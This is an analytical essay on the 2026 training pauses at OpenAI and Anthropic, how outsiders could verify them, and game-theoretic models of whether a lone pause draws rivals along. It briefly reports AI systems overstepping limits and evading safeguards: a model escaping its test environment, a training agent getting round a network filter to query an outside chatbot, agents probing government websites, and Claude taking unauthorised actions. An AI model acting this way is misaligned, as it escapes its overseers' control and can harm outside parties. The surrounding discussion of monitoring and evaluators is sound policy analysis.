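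| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model escaped its test environment | An agent got round a network filter | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | No end date | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Existing products | Work on less capable models | Products and smaller research |
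| Who decided when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Meanwhile, its staff studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departed from what people intended. The company also expanded its monitoring. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, put the extra computing power this required at about 20 percent of what the monitored work already used, and considered that a substantial amount.

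OpenAI kept selling its products, and on 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so heavy that the company soon closed its $200 subscription to new customers. Siddiqui mentioned this shortage of computing power and Altman's talk of a safety pause together, with some sarcasm. Siddiqui had a fair point, because a company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training if it can use the idle machines to serve customers. But the shortage can hardly explain the August pause, which ended before Astra came out.

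The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training evaded a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September it was also reported that OpenAI had halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

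Both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, so they are weaker evidence of restraint than a pause made when nothing has gone wrong. A company that has lost control of an agent may have to stop for a while, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. But such a pause is poor advertising, because the company has to admit the failure to explain it.

### Anthropic's delay

In February, Anthropic gave up its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* took its title from this change.

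Anthropic slowed some work over the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused training in some environments while it strengthened them and added real-time monitoring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. In its post about the incidents, Anthropic also asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

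The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November had no such trigger. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several first steps towards rules that he wanted Congress to impose on every leading company. He said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. If the company was not satisfied by January, it would wait longer.

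Amodei also described how Anthropic was using the time. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These figures come from Anthropic, but they describe a larger change than a later release date.

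Much of the company's work continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, but customers could keep using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November.

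In the same essay Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Anthropic probably chose a shorter wait for itself because a long one would do it more harm if its rivals did not have to wait too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

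### Who could check the delay

*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, made the most pointed criticism of the delay, questioning how anyone outside Anthropic would know it had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original date in November and would not see pretraining begin. Anthropic would also decide for itself when its safety work was good enough.

The same post contains some of the best evidence that the delay is real. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic had to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. According to Tech Trenches, the company stated in its 26 October filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even this critic accepted that Anthropic had postponed something.

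Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm much more. By 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi praised the commitment but thought the companies were not giving the evaluators everything "employee-like access" suggested, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. If so, the evaluators may find it easier to confirm that a training run has not started than to judge whether the company is using its models during the 14-day wait for safety research or for research on new capabilities.

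Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its internal data and interview its staff that autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. The finding supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. It also relies on data and interviews from a company that was then calling for a slower pace.

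### What rival companies did

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It argued for limits on how much smarter than people a "superintelligence" could become, with the limits rising as safety methods improved. Before going past each level of capability, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with people's continued ability to monitor the model.

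OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay with one of its own, but it promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI regards perplexity as the nearest thing it has to an IQ score for models. The figures were commercially sensitive because rivals could use them to estimate, though only roughly, how fast OpenAI was moving. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, UA.News reported.

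OpenAI also replied to those who doubted that its pauses had set it back. It said that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The complaint about rivals' standards is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI, since its rivals could not easily check what it had stopped.

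Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei wanted to restrain. Google released the models before Anthropic announced its delay, so it was not refusing to match that delay. But Hassabis had already supported the September essay, and the releases show that his support required little of Google.

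Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that "we must not agree to hand society over to AI" after reports of a striking mathematical result by Claude. He was expressing a general worry about AI and did not commit Meta to a pause.

### Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump rejected the call to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", but his administration accepted other parts of Amodei's plan. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would check the companies. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both the accord and the hotline.

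Chinese commentary was hostile for a different reason. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to keep China out of international decisions about AI. Alberto, summarising reactions to the essay, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping.

The Chinese had some grounds to suspect that the slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead. Amodei wanted China to join the slowdown eventually, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from it, and in November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In 1958, Eisenhower's scientists had privately recommended a test halt in order to preserve an American lead in nuclear weapons.

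These Chinese and American objections were to the September call for general restraint. A delay at one company requires nothing of either government, so an official who distrusts the wider plan has no need to oppose the delay.

### Shareholders and regulators

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The delay was announced eleven days later, and the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Some people had already read the September essay as marketing for the offering, and it was easy to read the November essay as promoting the stock.

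The rise in the share price is weak evidence for that charge. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of the same day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. Tech Trenches admitted it could not say how much of the increase came from the essay. If the blog is right about the prospectus, investors had also known about the delay for five weeks, so the share price should already have reflected its cost. In August, Heath had expected a step like OpenAI's pause to produce a strong market reaction at a listed company. The events of 30 November were a poor test of that because of the index change and the earlier disclosure.

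The prospectus also weakens the idea that Anthropic invented the delay to please investors. Anthropic had decided on the delay before the offering and described it among the risks, warning that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A wish for publicity may still explain why Amodei emphasized the delay so heavily at the end of November, even if Anthropic had a different reason for the delay itself.

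Other critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, had already accused it in 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to do this. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that regulating the leading companies would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but never addressed how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

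Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. His November proposals partly answer those accusations. He wants the law to apply only to companies at the frontier, to let states impose stricter rules, and to leave AI companies liable for harm even when they comply with it. A company seeking mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for the last two. But a small company would face the rules as soon as it caught up with the leaders, which is when they would gain most from having it regulated.

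Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than the essay. In October a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked, and a company lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok has defended the company more generally, arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating these rules in public and already distrust the industry. The bill itself will be better evidence than either argument, especially since Amodei has not said what level of capability should trigger the restrictions.

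### Those who thought it too small

Many of the people most worried about AI believed Anthropic and were still disappointed. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises an earlier comparison of the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

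Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want an early pause in AI research, followed by hard negotiation with Beijing. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Zvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would support one if every country and company took part, because the answer would show whether he objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone.

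Amodei responded to criticism that the slowdown was small by saying that six weeks is "very substantial" in this industry. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In October he had pointed out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

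He and his critics judge the delay by different standards. Six weeks could decide which company is ahead, but would slow AI as a whole much less. If Anthropic worked at twice last year's pace but lost six weeks of progress every year, with no other research to make up for it, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as last year. The actual loss should be smaller, because some research is continuing. The delay can therefore hurt Anthropic while giving safety research little time to catch up.

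### What the polls can tell

Supporters of regulation sometimes cite polls that show voters on their side. In February, *Transformer* reported on one by AIPN, an advocacy group. Mark Beall, AIPN's president of government affairs, said that voters would rather ban AI and lose its benefits than leave the industry unregulated. *Transformer* advised caution, as with any poll by an advocacy group.

The poll was about regulation and came months before OpenAI's first pause, so it cannot show whether people believe the companies stopped what they said they had stopped, or whether a pause improves their opinion of a company. People who want strict rules may want them because they distrust voluntary promises. The press reaction gives only a rough idea of public opinion, though some of it was scornful. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically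 wished there were someone who could do something about it.

### The charges of 1958 and those of 2026

Western governments called the Soviet test halt propaganda because of its timing, its exit clause, its lack of inspection and the weapons it left in place. Anthropic's critics have made similar complaints on all four points, but the two cases differ in important ways.

The complaint about timing was stronger in 1958, because Moscow had just finished its tests. Anthropic, by contrast, put off a training run that it had planned to begin that month, although having released new models three weeks earlier made waiting easier.

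Khrushchev's exit clause depended on what his rivals did, whereas Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Google training another model would not release Anthropic from its promise, so Google will not be blamed when Anthropic resumes work. The delay is therefore less useful as propaganda than the Soviet halt was, and puts less pressure on rivals.

The most serious complaint in both cases is about inspection. Outsiders have less evidence now, because a training run leaves no sign comparable to a large open-air explosion, which was hard to hide. However, Moscow invited nobody in to confirm its halt, while Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to outside evaluators. Those evaluators could answer much of the complaint if the companies let them see enough and let them publish what they find.

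The continued sale of Claude and ChatGPT proves about as little about the companies' sincerity as the Soviet stockpile did about Moscow's. Neither company had said it would withdraw its products. Anyone who thinks the existing models are already too dangerous has reason to ask for more, but not to think the pauses were insincere.

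## Could one AI developer's or country's pause bring its rivals along?

A pause by one AI company is most likely to bring its rivals along if they fear the same disaster and can see that the company has slowed down. The same is true of countries, but no higher authority can force Beijing to match a halt by Washington the way Congress could force Google and OpenAI to match a delay by Anthropic.

A company's pause and a country's pause also put different leads at risk. If Anthropic alone paused, the United States would keep its full lead over China as long as another American company was about as advanced. If all the leading American companies paused together, their ranking would stay the same, but the country's lead over China would shrink.

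### Rivalry between companies

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

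A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's improves. "Racing" means advancing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as unprofitable as the actual risk does.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
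|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The term 1 − g is the extra speed of a racing firm. This extra speed is worth α − β to each firm if both race, and α to a firm whose rival's speed stays the same.

A lone pause could succeed or fail in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently and do better than if they had raced. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have received by racing throughout. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a leader that expects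 its rival to keep racing will not slow down.

In this model, a rival that is behind races whether or not it plans to cooperate later. If a trailing company keeps releasing models after Anthropic's delay, the delay has not necessarily failed. A company that pauses can tell whether its pause is working only once the rival catches up, which is late to find out.

Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. So a company that is frightened enough has a selfish reason to pause alone.

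### How quickly rivals would notice

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Real companies can use an AI system internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before progress becomes visible. By the time its rival can respond, a firm that secretly speeds up has built a lead of (1 − g) times the lag.

Their formula becomes simple if the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 and the other values come from one of their illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3). Pacing together for good is then worth 0.400 to each firm. A firm that cheats and is found out after a lag L gets

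0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

A firm that cheats gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once, which makes cheating not worthwhile, but 0.417 if the rival never notices, which is enough to make it worthwhile. Cheating starts to benefit the firm when the rival takes longer than about 0.6 of the model's time units to notice. These units don't translate into months, so the example can't be used to work out how often anyone should inspect a laboratory. It shows that faster detection can make a slowdown last even if the firms don't trust each other any more than before.

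Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators could help by tracking a company's internal progress. But the evaluators can shorten the lag only if they are free to tell rivals what they find. Both companies need evaluators, because those at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic about Google's progress.

The model has only two firms, which care only about profits and agree about the risk. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so it leaves out one of the main benefits Anthropic claims for its delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the staff moving to safety projects come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams.

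### How much of a lead does six weeks use up?

In the simplest estimate, the leading company makes no progress while paused, and its rival advances at the leader's previous speed. The leader then loses a share of its lead equal to the length of the delay divided by the length of the lead. The table uses Amodei's estimates of a few months for the lead between American companies and at most six to twelve months for their lead over Chinese ones.

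| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 60 days | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% |

Six weeks is therefore nearly half of a typical lead over another American company, but a quarter or less of a typical lead over a Chinese one. If the research Anthropic is continuing recovered a third of the lost time, the remaining delay would use up 15 percent of a six-month lead and 8 percent of a twelve-month one.

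The other rows cover the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised and the longer waits Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The table exaggerates how much of its lead a company would lose by waiting, since other work would go on, but a company that waited 90 days alone could still lose much of a three-month lead with every new model. Four six-week delays would use up 92 percent of a six-month lead.

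### Rivalry between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common argument that a state always does better by racing to build superintelligence, whatever its rival does. It uses a model in which two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

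The model gives a safe victory a value of 1. Losing control of the AI costs C, which can be much larger than 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control, and if it paused there is none. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. With p as the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

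C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))p / 0.15 − 1.

It should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)p / 0.15 − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1). If a state pauses while its rival races, its lead shrinks by 0.15 on the model's scale. "Well ahead" means a lead of 0.3, twice that loss.

| The state's position | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is at least |
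|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Well ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Well behind | 3.9 | 17.8 |

If evenly matched rivals rate the harm from losing control below 1.6, both race. Above 8.9, both pause even without assurance that the other will. Between those values, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will pause only if it expects the other to. A unilateral pause could help in this range by changing that expectation.

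A large lead lets the leader pause regardless of what its rival does, but it also means the follower needs a stronger fear of disaster to join in, because racing is the follower's best chance of winning. If C is 3, for example, level rivals could agree to pause, whereas a state well ahead would pause alone while its rival kept racing.

More uncertainty makes pausing easier. Doubling σ lowers the two figures for evenly matched rivals to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither rival can be confident that a sprint would win.

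Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control as more damaging. They cite expert warnings, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows concern more than willingness to stop, and Trump has rejected a slowdown since they wrote. Their model also assumes that both states agree on C, that each government acts as one person, and that the contest ends when one side wins. Each state in the model chooses only once, so neither can watch the other and respond.

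### Why an agreement might have a time limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about responding in time. Gan, an economist, models a follower country that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. A six-week delay therefore uses up about 12 percent of the available time, rather than the 23 percent it would use if catching up took six months.

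If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but they keep installing computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster.

| Months since both countries paused | Time a secret programme needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
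| 24 | 5.74 months |

The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own work within that time. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries would accept. In his example, lasting cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country that cheats and is caught falls back to the race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Keeping that chance at 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring as the available time shrinks. After 18.9 months, that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

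An agreement between near equals is harder to keep. Even at the beginning, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader.

Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, taking the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, and that being overtaken temporarily is decisive. But in his own simulation, a leader that waits out a three-year pause and is overtaken often still reaches the most advanced level first, so it would have less reason to worry. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the general point that the longer a pause lasts, the faster inspection needs to be.

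### What could outsiders see in 1958, and what can they see now?

In 1958 distant instruments could miss small underground tests, but months without a detection were good evidence that the Soviet Union was not exploding large bombs in the air at its known sites.

AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test because, as Gan points out, companies use the same chips to serve customers, improve their models and do safety research. Someone who measured a data centre's electricity use would struggle to tell whether it was pretraining the next Claude or answering questions with the current one. A company that had paused training might still use as much electricity as before.

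Patell and Guest explain that a country making promises about its AI has to prove to its rivals that its known systems are as it describes them and that it has no powerful secret ones. To prove the second, it might have to let others track large amounts of computing power across its territory. A company that pauses has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since evaluators in its offices may not know about machines it rents elsewhere.

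The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, which Gan uses as his test case, would have both countries declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training could take place only in audited centres.

Auditing an AI pause looks more like inspecting a cut-off in plutonium production than inspecting a test halt. A seismic station could detect a Soviet bomb without revealing how it worked, but an auditor who examines training records might learn how to build a better model. Moscow had refused inspectors of that kind even when it accepted control posts. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, so his estimate of what countries would accept leaves out their fear of exposing secrets.

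One advantage for AI inspectors is that a large training run takes weeks or months, so they would have many chances to discover it before it produced a finished model.

### Which promises are believable?

Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. They are not writing about a pause in development, but a pause raises the same problem, because a country that promises restraint today may have much more to gain by breaking its word later.

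In their game, a state that may be restrained or aggressive first sends a costly signal. Its rival, unsure which type it faces, then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it against the rival.

They consider two more kinds of cost alongside Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. The examples in the table apply all four to an AI pause.

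| Kind of cost | When the promising side pays | Example in an AI pause | Does it make restraint believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A legal penalty for training early | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Six weeks of lost progress | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Years of paying for evaluators | No |
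| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit of money or chips | Possibly, if the deposit is large enough |

Sunk and installment costs fail as signals in this game because an aggressive state would accept them too. It has even more reason than a restrained state to avoid a preventive war, since it wants to dominate its rivals later. If dominance is worth 10 to it, it will still send a signal that costs 4.

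Tying hands instead works by attaching a penalty to breaking the promise. If a state would lose 12 by breaking its promise and gain 10 from dominance, it keeps its word even if it is aggressive, so its rival doesn't need to know whether it is. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a government's reputation could be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it.

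They find reducible costs more promising, and suggest keeping American chips in a country outside American control. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. But the deposit of chips would have to be enormous, and a dominant state might take it back by force.

Anthropic's lost weeks are a sunk cost, but this result understates their value as a sign of sincerity. It depends on a prize so large that an insincere state would give up almost anything to stay in the contest. The publicity from a six-week pause is worth much less, so an insincere company might well decide not to give up nearly half of its lead over a rival for it.

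### Who could put pressure on the others?

Fallout reached people who had nothing to do with the tests, whereas a training run harms nobody while it is under way. Google's customers would notice no difference if Google refused to pause, so customers are unlikely to support an AI pause the way Japanese public opinion supported the test halt. Companies that AI agents have hacked do have a grievance, but they would probably ask for better containment before slower training.

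A company's own staff are in a stronger position, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh cite, had 1,386 signatures and urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Congress and the state legislatures could do even more, because they can turn one company's practice into a rule for all companies. For them, a lone pause may be most useful as proof that a company can stop for a while and survive.

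American leaders have to think about voters. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the institute campaigns for that policy, and people can hold this view without voting on it. If allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment wanted a halt, they could also put the kind of pressure on Washington that Dulles feared in 1958.

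Beijing does not face competitive elections, so pressure would have to come mainly from governments whose support it wants, including many in Asia and Africa. They would be more likely to apply that pressure after an AI accident had harmed their own people. Beijing could still answer, as its state media already do, that a slowdown is meant to hold China back. More generally, Patell and Guest argue that other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but that a state that expected AI to make it dominant might not care.

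### Would a lone pause only change who leads?

Critics say a country that pauses alone hands its lead to a rival. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute commentary that said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentary cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this objection. In the model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a pause by the second-place firm does not reduce it, and a pause by the leader reduces it only until the rival overtakes.

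In Gan's simulations, much depends on what happens afterwards. The simulations assume a 75 percent risk of catastrophe for a single country developing AI at full speed, so the differences between scenarios matter more than the absolute risk figures.

| What is assumed about the follower | Both countries race | Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research |
|---|---|---|
| It stops being dangerous once the leader finishes | 80% | 29% |
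| It continues to the end with weaker safety research | 99% | 94% |
| It also continues, but adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

In the first case a lone pause does almost as well as a matched one, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, but in the second it achieves very little. A leader that pauses alone therefore needs to either keep its lead and use it to end the danger from its rival, or get its rival to adopt what it has learned about safety. In this scenario, the rival overtakes the leader if the pause lasts more than twelve months.

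Badly designed restraint can even do harm. One rule that Gan tests slows the leader whenever its monthly risk exceeds a ceiling. The rule takes effect mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Total risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by a country with a short lead, but much weaker against a six-week delay by one of several leading American companies, because the others carry on and the United States keeps its lead. For the same reason, the delay does little to reduce the danger directly. Its value depends on the safety work Anthropic does in that time and on whether other companies or Congress follow.

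### Making a pause harder to dismiss

These models and the difficulty of seeing inside a laboratory suggest several ways to design a more convincing pause:

- **Publish the plan first.** The company should say in advance when it had meant to start training, what it will stop and what would end the pause. Outsiders can then compare its later conduct with the plan.
- **Account for all the computing power.** Evaluators should be able to see how the company uses its machines, including rented ones, and to publish their findings without its approval.
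- **Report the work that continues.** If smaller experiments recover four of the six lost weeks, the pause has cost two weeks, and rivals should know that.
- **Put something at stake.** A company could leave a large sum with an independent body and lose it if evaluators found that it had resumed early.
- **Share the safety research.** In Gan's simulations, this makes the difference between a lone pause that achieves very little and one that halves the risk.
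- **Offer rivals something for joining.** A company could promise six weeks whatever happens and six more if two named competitors also stop. A rival that wanted a slowdown but feared being alone in it would then have a specific offer to accept, and one that refused would have to explain why.
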